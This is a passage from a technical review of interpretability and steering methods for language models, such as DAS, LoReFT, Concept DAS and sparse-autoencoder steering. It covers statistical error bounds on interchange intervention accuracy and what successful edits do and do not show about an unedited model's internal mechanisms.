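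Li and colleagues then added "a and b" to the algorithm and found a subspace for it at a later position. In a second round, they separated a from b. They concluded that the network computes "a and b" before combining it with c, rather than using the equivalent formula "(a or c) and (b or c)". DAS could have tested this algorithm from the start, but the buckets gave the researchers a reason to propose it.

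The same method helps with the lists of linked items that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied. In lists of ten groups, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct seemed to look up an item by its group's position mainly when the group was one of the first three or the last. Selecting new inputs by this rule gave an IIA of 90%, and selecting them with autoencoder features gave 98%. Swaps between these positions should change the answer, so an edit with no effect would not score this well.

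By contrast, when Li and colleagues trained MDAS to find the language of cities in Llama-3.1-8B, the subspace had an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out data. Sorting the inputs produced groups dominated by English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, with an IIA of about 98% within each language. But two English-speaking cities have the same value for language, so swapping between them should not change the answer, and an intervention that did nothing would also pass. The high scores are therefore poor evidence that the subspace holds language even for these cities. Li and colleagues conclude that MDAS isolated language by losing much of the information about it.

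### Error bounds when researchers keep checking

IIA also has sampling error. Researchers often check the score during an experiment and stop when it seems high enough, which makes an ordinary confidence interval too narrow. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts intervals from sequential statistics that stay valid however often researchers check the score.

For n independent swaps, with n fixed in advance, the true IIA lies within

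√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured value with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and 1,000 swaps give a margin of 4.3 percentage points.

To allow a check after every swap, one can divide the permitted error probability δ among the checks. The n-th check uses δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²) in place of δ in the formula. These amounts add up to δ, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, so the probability that any of the intervals misses the true value is at most δ. The intervals are wider as a result, with a margin of 9.5 points after 1,000 swaps.

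Asiaee also uses a method that gives narrower intervals when the results vary little. It works like a series of bets against a candidate value for the true IIA. If that value is right, the bets are fair, and the chance that the original stake ever grows 20-fold is at most 5%. A researcher can therefore rule the value out once the stake has grown that much.

In one experiment, Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a smaller version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test swapped a random selection of those 256 units between two images, in both networks. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the networks agreed 99.0% of the time. Establishing that agreement was at least 90% took 64 tests with the betting method and 1,141 with the simpler bound. When the chance was 50%, agreement fell to 68.9%, so a narrow interval for one kind of swap is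 little evidence of how well the networks agree under a more drastic one.

A researcher who tests many layers and reports the best must widen the interval again. One simple correction is to divide δ by the number of candidates. For the best of 32 layers, with 1,000 swaps at each and no early stopping, this widens the margin from 4.3 to 6.0 points. Researchers who use DAS often report the best layer or the best of several runs, so their scores can be too high unless they retest the selected layer or run on fresh data.

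Small test sets make this more serious. MIB has 50 color questions in each of its two test sets, and 50 independent swaps would give a margin of 19 points. The neural-network extension of DAS raised Llama's score for answer position from 91% to 94%, a difference too small to interpret from those percentages alone. Asiaee recommends testing both methods on the same swaps and analysing the differences, which can detect smaller improvements.

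### From templates to other text

These intervals apply only to inputs like those in the sample. The two ways of splitting RAVEL give some idea of the results on other inputs. The table shows Cause scores for MDAS.

| Attribute | New templates, familiar items | New items, familiar templates |
|---|---|---|
| Laureate's gender | 73.0 | 78.0 |
| Laureate's field | 72.0 | 58.0 |
| Laureate's country of birth | 72.8 | 28.0 |
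| Laureate's year of birth | 12.3 | 2.0 |
| City's language | 20.0 | 51.7 |

The subspace for country of birth worked on most new prompts about familiar people, but seldom on new people. It may have captured facts about the people in the training data instead of a general way of representing countries. The subspace for a city's language failed more often on new prompts than on new cities. Success on one kind of new input is therefore weak evidence of success on another, and an average over all the attributes would hide both failures.

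An average over pairs can also hide which inputs the hypothesis fails on. If a swap succeeds exactly when both inputs belong to a particular 80% of the dataset, IIA is 64%, the same as if every input failed in 36% of its swaps. The hypothesis may describe most inputs well in the first case, but may not be reliable for any input in the second.

A high average supports a prediction about new pairs drawn in the same way. It is also evidence that the model uses the subspace on those inputs if the swaps call for changes, leave other attributes alone and succeed where false rules fail. It does not support predictions about prompts that the model answers incorrectly, because both benchmarks remove most or all of them, or about most ordinary text. Some of RAVEL's source prompts are Wikipedia sentences, so the tests cover whether a city's country can be copied out of ordinary writing. But the base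 prompts, where Llama has to use the copied value, all come from templates.

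## What a successful edit shows about the unedited model

LoReFT can make a chat model decline almost every request with a rank-4 edit to one hidden state. This result alone may not show that the unedited model already computes with subspaces like the one the edit changes, and *ReFT* leaves open whether the edit relies on pathways that the unedited model uses. *ReFT* does argue, from the success of low-rank edits in teaching a base model to follow instructions, that a subspace spread over many neurons can control a vast number of tasks. It calls this a serious challenge to work that interprets neurons one at a time.

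Even the claim that successful edits challenge research on single neurons seems too strong. An edit along a direction that mixes many neurons changes them all at once, so it could succeed even if each neuron had a separate role.

We can't tell from LoReFT's training loss whether an edit sets a variable that the model already uses or gives the later layers an input they have never received. LoReFT has no algorithm to match, so its loss falls in both cases whenever the model produces the desired text.

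### Reciting a stored text and a random one

The memorisation test in *ReFT* seems to include both cases, because a rank-one edit could make LLaMA-7B recite 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* but at most 128 random tokens.

The low rank matters less here because the prompt was always the same. Training can turn one fixed state h into any other state h* by aligning the direction with h* − h and choosing the matching value. For a single prompt, a rank-one edit can therefore do anything that replacing the whole state can do, so its success is no evidence that the model stores a variable along that direction.

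The weights probably already contained *Alice*, but they did not contain the random sequence, so the edit had to supply that information. LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. If each is equally likely, specifying one takes about 15 bits, and specifying 128 takes about 1,900. The edit's 4,097 parameters can hold about 65,600 bits at 16 bits each, which is more than enough. The frozen layers then turned one altered vector into a sequence they had not been trained to produce.

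The same kind of edit, trained with the same loss, can bring out stored content or supply new content. We can tell the two apart here because we know roughly what was in the training data, and because the *Alice* passage was 16 times as long as the longest random sequence, which suggests that the model supplied much of the passage. We have no such comparison for an edit that improves commonsense reasoning.

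In the test with 256 prompts and random answers, one direction and one value had to work for every prompt, so the low rank did restrict the edit. The researchers take the result as evidence that token identities overlap in the hidden state and that a learned direction can help separate them. But the later layers may have used the direction only because of the edit, so the test does not show that the unedited model represents token identities along it.

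### Editing facts where they are not stored

Research on changing facts in a model's weights faces the same problem. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a form of activation patching, often called causal tracing, to locate facts in language models, and then changed those facts with rank-one edits to the weights. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that such edits also work on weights where, according to the tracing, the fact is not stored, so a successful edit does not confirm that tracing found the right place.

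Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation, which is that patching one direction in an MLP is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit of its weights. Let a be the MLP's hidden state on the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", and let W be the matrix that turns this state into the MLP's output. Suppose a swap with a prompt about the Colosseum moves a by an amount c along a direction v, and the model then answers "Rome". The swap changes the MLP's output by

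W(a + cv) − Wa = cWv

A weight edit can instead leave a unchanged and add the rank-one matrix (Wv)kᵀ to W, which changes the output by (k · a)Wv. On this prompt, the edit has exactly the same effect as the swap if k · a = c, for example when k = ca/‖a‖². On another prompt with hidden state a₂, the edit adds (k · a₂)Wv to the output, so an edit meant to change only one fact needs a k nearly perpendicular to the hidden states for other facts.

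This calculation would work even if the MLP had not stored the tower's location. Wv only has to be a vector that leads the later layers to output "Rome", and the swap can get its c from a part of v that W ignores, as in the dormant-pathway objection. A successful edit is therefore evidence about how later layers respond to a change at that point, but not about where the fact came from.

The mismatch that Hase and colleagues found could also mean that tracing is wrong about some locations. Patching can miss a component if other components take over its role when it changes. Makelov and colleagues' argument doesn't rule out such errors, because it shows only that editing can succeed in the wrong place.

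Related questions are a better test of whether an edit changed the fact itself. If a model now places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it should also place it in Italy. Makelov and colleagues cite two studies in which editing a single fact often left its logical consequences unchanged. This suggests many edits change an answer without changing the information behind it, although a model might also store the related facts separately.

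### Detecting a concept and producing it

For steering, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, scored detection and control separately. In the detection test, a method has to distinguish text that contains a concept from text that does not. In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method tries to bring in the concept, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model then rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean

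3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which counts as zero if any rating is zero. An answer that mentions the bridge fluently but ignores the question scores 0, while ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5.

Linear probes scored 0.940 on detection, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, but only 0.098 out of 2 on steering. LoReFT scored 0.741 on steering, and asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. Wu and colleagues conclude that better detection does not directly lead to better steering.

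One reason may be that the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the state. Suppose the hidden state is (h₁, h₂) = (s + n, n), where s is the strength of the concept and n is something unrelated. A probe can recover s exactly as h₁ − h₂, so its direction is (1, −1). But when the concept gets stronger, only h₁ rises. Pushing the state along the probe's direction would also lower h₂, and so change n. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, cite an earlier brain-imaging result on this problem. Because of it, they treat the directions that a sparse autoencoder uses to rebuild the state, rather than those it uses to read it, as the autoencoder's representations of concepts.

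LoReFT's higher steering score does not show that it found the model's own representation of the concept either. LoReFT was trained on example answers that already contained the concept, so it could have learned any direction that made such answers more likely.

### Later results on the benchmark

Bao and colleagues raised the steering scores by training a vector's strength together with its direction. Their best version adds the vector only to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, while conventional steering also adds it to every token the model generates. The table shows overall scores on 500 concepts for the two Gemma models and 100 concepts for Qwen. Both rows for trained vectors use the new training scheme and an objective that favors answers with the concept over answers without it.

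| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Trained vector, four prompt tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |
| Trained vector, all tokens | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.777 | – |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | – | 0.546 | – |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.322 | – |

Prompting no longer performs best in every case, but the comparison between the two kinds of trained vector is more relevant to the question of mechanism. Bao and colleagues report that the two kinds work in different ways and have different optimal directions, although they steer the same model at the same layer towards the same concepts. Both are effective, so if the model represents a concept along one direction, at least one of the vectors works without having found it.

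A low score can also be misleading. With a simpler objective and the strength fixed at 1 during training, vectors applied to all tokens scored 0.072 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.024 on Gemma-2-9B. When the strength was also trained, the scores rose to 0.736 and 0.821, so the earlier low scores were not evidence that the models lacked a usable direction for these concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen make a similar case for sparse autoencoders, which had done poorly in the original comparison. They matched features in Gemma-2-9B to the tags users give Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", by how well each feature's activity predicted the tag. On several of the site's forums, steering with the best-matching features scored about as well as LoRA had in 2025, though still below prompting. Their procedure also screened features for their effect on the output, but skipping this step made little difference,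 so features chosen for detection did steer well in this test.

This is only a partial rebuttal. Jørgensen and Hansen were free to choose concepts for which the autoencoder had good features. Prompting did better with their tags than with the benchmark's labels, so the tags were probably easier. The LoRA score they compared against came from the original concepts. They also found that the judge had given a concept score of 0 to some answers that were on the right topic or close to it, so small differences between methods on this benchmark may not mean much.

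### Concept DAS: swaps with the model's own output as the target

Concept DAS keeps more of the original DAS than LoReFT does. The base is an ordinary instruction, and the source comes with a request to include the concept. The method swaps a learned direction from the source run into the base run, then trains that direction to make the next-word probabilities match those of the source run. Bao (2026), in *Concept Distributed Alignment Search for Faithful Representation Steering*, gives the main part of the loss as

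L = (1/n) Σ JS(p′ₖ, pₖ)

Here p′ₖ is the distribution over the k-th token of an answer after the swap, pₖ is the distribution in the unedited source run, and n is the length of the answer. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages how far each distribution is from the midpoint between them:

JS(p, q) = ½KL(p‖m) + ½KL(q‖m), with m = (p + q)/2

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. The loss is zero when the edited model behaves exactly as it would with the request in its prompt. Pushing the concept further increases the loss, which is why this method showed little of the excess effect that cross-entropy produces. Bao compares the method to self-distillation, in which a model learns to act as if it still had an instruction that has been removed. Bao also reports that the method steers effectively while preserving general abilities.

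Concept DAS works only for variables that directly determine the output. In MIB's multiple-choice questions, for example, swapping in the source answer's position should make the model output the base question's label at that position, such as "B". If the source question uses other labels, the source run gives "B" almost no probability, so its output distribution is the wrong target. Ordinary DAS avoids this problem because its algorithm specifies "B" as the target.

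Bao's test results on MIB are consistent with this. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in percent for Gemma-2-2B, first at the best layer and then averaged over all layers.

| Questions and variable | Concept DAS | DAS | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colors, answer letter | 95 / 89 | 97 / 95 | 100 / 61 |
| Colors, answer position | 77 / 63 | 93 / 77 | 77 / 44 |
| ARC science, answer letter | 97 / 93 | 94 / 88 | 100 / 63 |
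| ARC science, answer position | 61 / 42 | 88 / 76 | 74 / 43 |

Concept DAS matches DAS fairly closely on the answer letter but falls well behind on the position. Bao first meant it as an improvement on DAS for finding variables, but realized in discussions with reviewers that this was a mistake, and now presents it as a steering method.

Distributed alignment search takes its inserted values from real source runs, which makes them more natural than LoReFT's, but matching the source run's output doesn't guarantee that the model computed it the same way. In the source run, later layers can attend directly to the words that request the concept. The base prompt has no such words, so the swapped direction may have to supply information that later layers normally get by attending to the instruction.

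### Control without a mechanism

Reliable control is useful even if nobody knows how it works, and people finetune models without needing to know the mechanism. Ostermann and colleagues define adaptation as any systematic method that reliably changes behavior to meet new requirements, and treat the mechanism as secondary to the outcome. Someone who wants a model to answer in German has little reason to care whether an edit uses an existing pathway or creates a new one, as long as the answers are good.

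But Ostermann and colleagues also write that steering methods "target specific causal variables", which is a claim about the mechanism. Reliable control does not establish that claim, and they concede in their discussion of limitations that changing a model's behavior does not mean that anyone has captured its reasoning or proved what causes the behavior.

An assessment of control also has to include the edit's effects on the model's other abilities. Ostermann and colleagues describe steering as highly specific, with little effect on other abilities. Bao and colleagues measured this effect on a small set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Gemma-2-9B solved 93% of them normally and 88.6% when the prompt also asked for a concept. It solved 66.8% with their best steering vectors applied only to the prompt, and 4.2% with the corresponding vectors applied to all tokens. Jørgensen and Hansen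 call steering with autoencoder features an exercise in "controlled damage", and these figures suggest that the description can also fit other steering methods.

The arithmetic prompts, at about 1,000 tokens, were also much longer than the benchmark's usual ones. On them, the steering score of the prompt-only vectors dropped from 0.803 to 0.39 on Gemma-2-2B but barely changed on Qwen2.5-32B (1.102 against 1.08). This difference could not have been predicted from the original scores. The practical reason to study an edit's mechanism is that knowing how the edit works could help predict where it will stop working.

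To find out whether a useful edit relies on something the model already does, researchers could take its subspace back to the unedited model:

1. Collect inputs on which the unedited model shows the behavior and similar inputs on which it doesn't. Check whether the values that the edit writes fall within the range of those on the first set.
2. Swap the natural values between the two sets. The behavior should appear in one direction and disappear in the other.
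3. Delete the subspace. The behavior should weaken more than it does after deleting other directions that vary as much.
4. Find the components that write to the subspace and those that read from it, as Makelov and colleagues did for the position of names in GPT-2.
5. Train an edit of the same size towards an arbitrary goal, such as a random sequence. If this is just as easy, the success of the original edit is weak evidence about the model.

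These tests could give different results for different parts of one edit. A rank-8 subspace might contain two directions that the model normally uses and six that only the edit uses, so researchers would need to repeat the tests on smaller subspaces within it.
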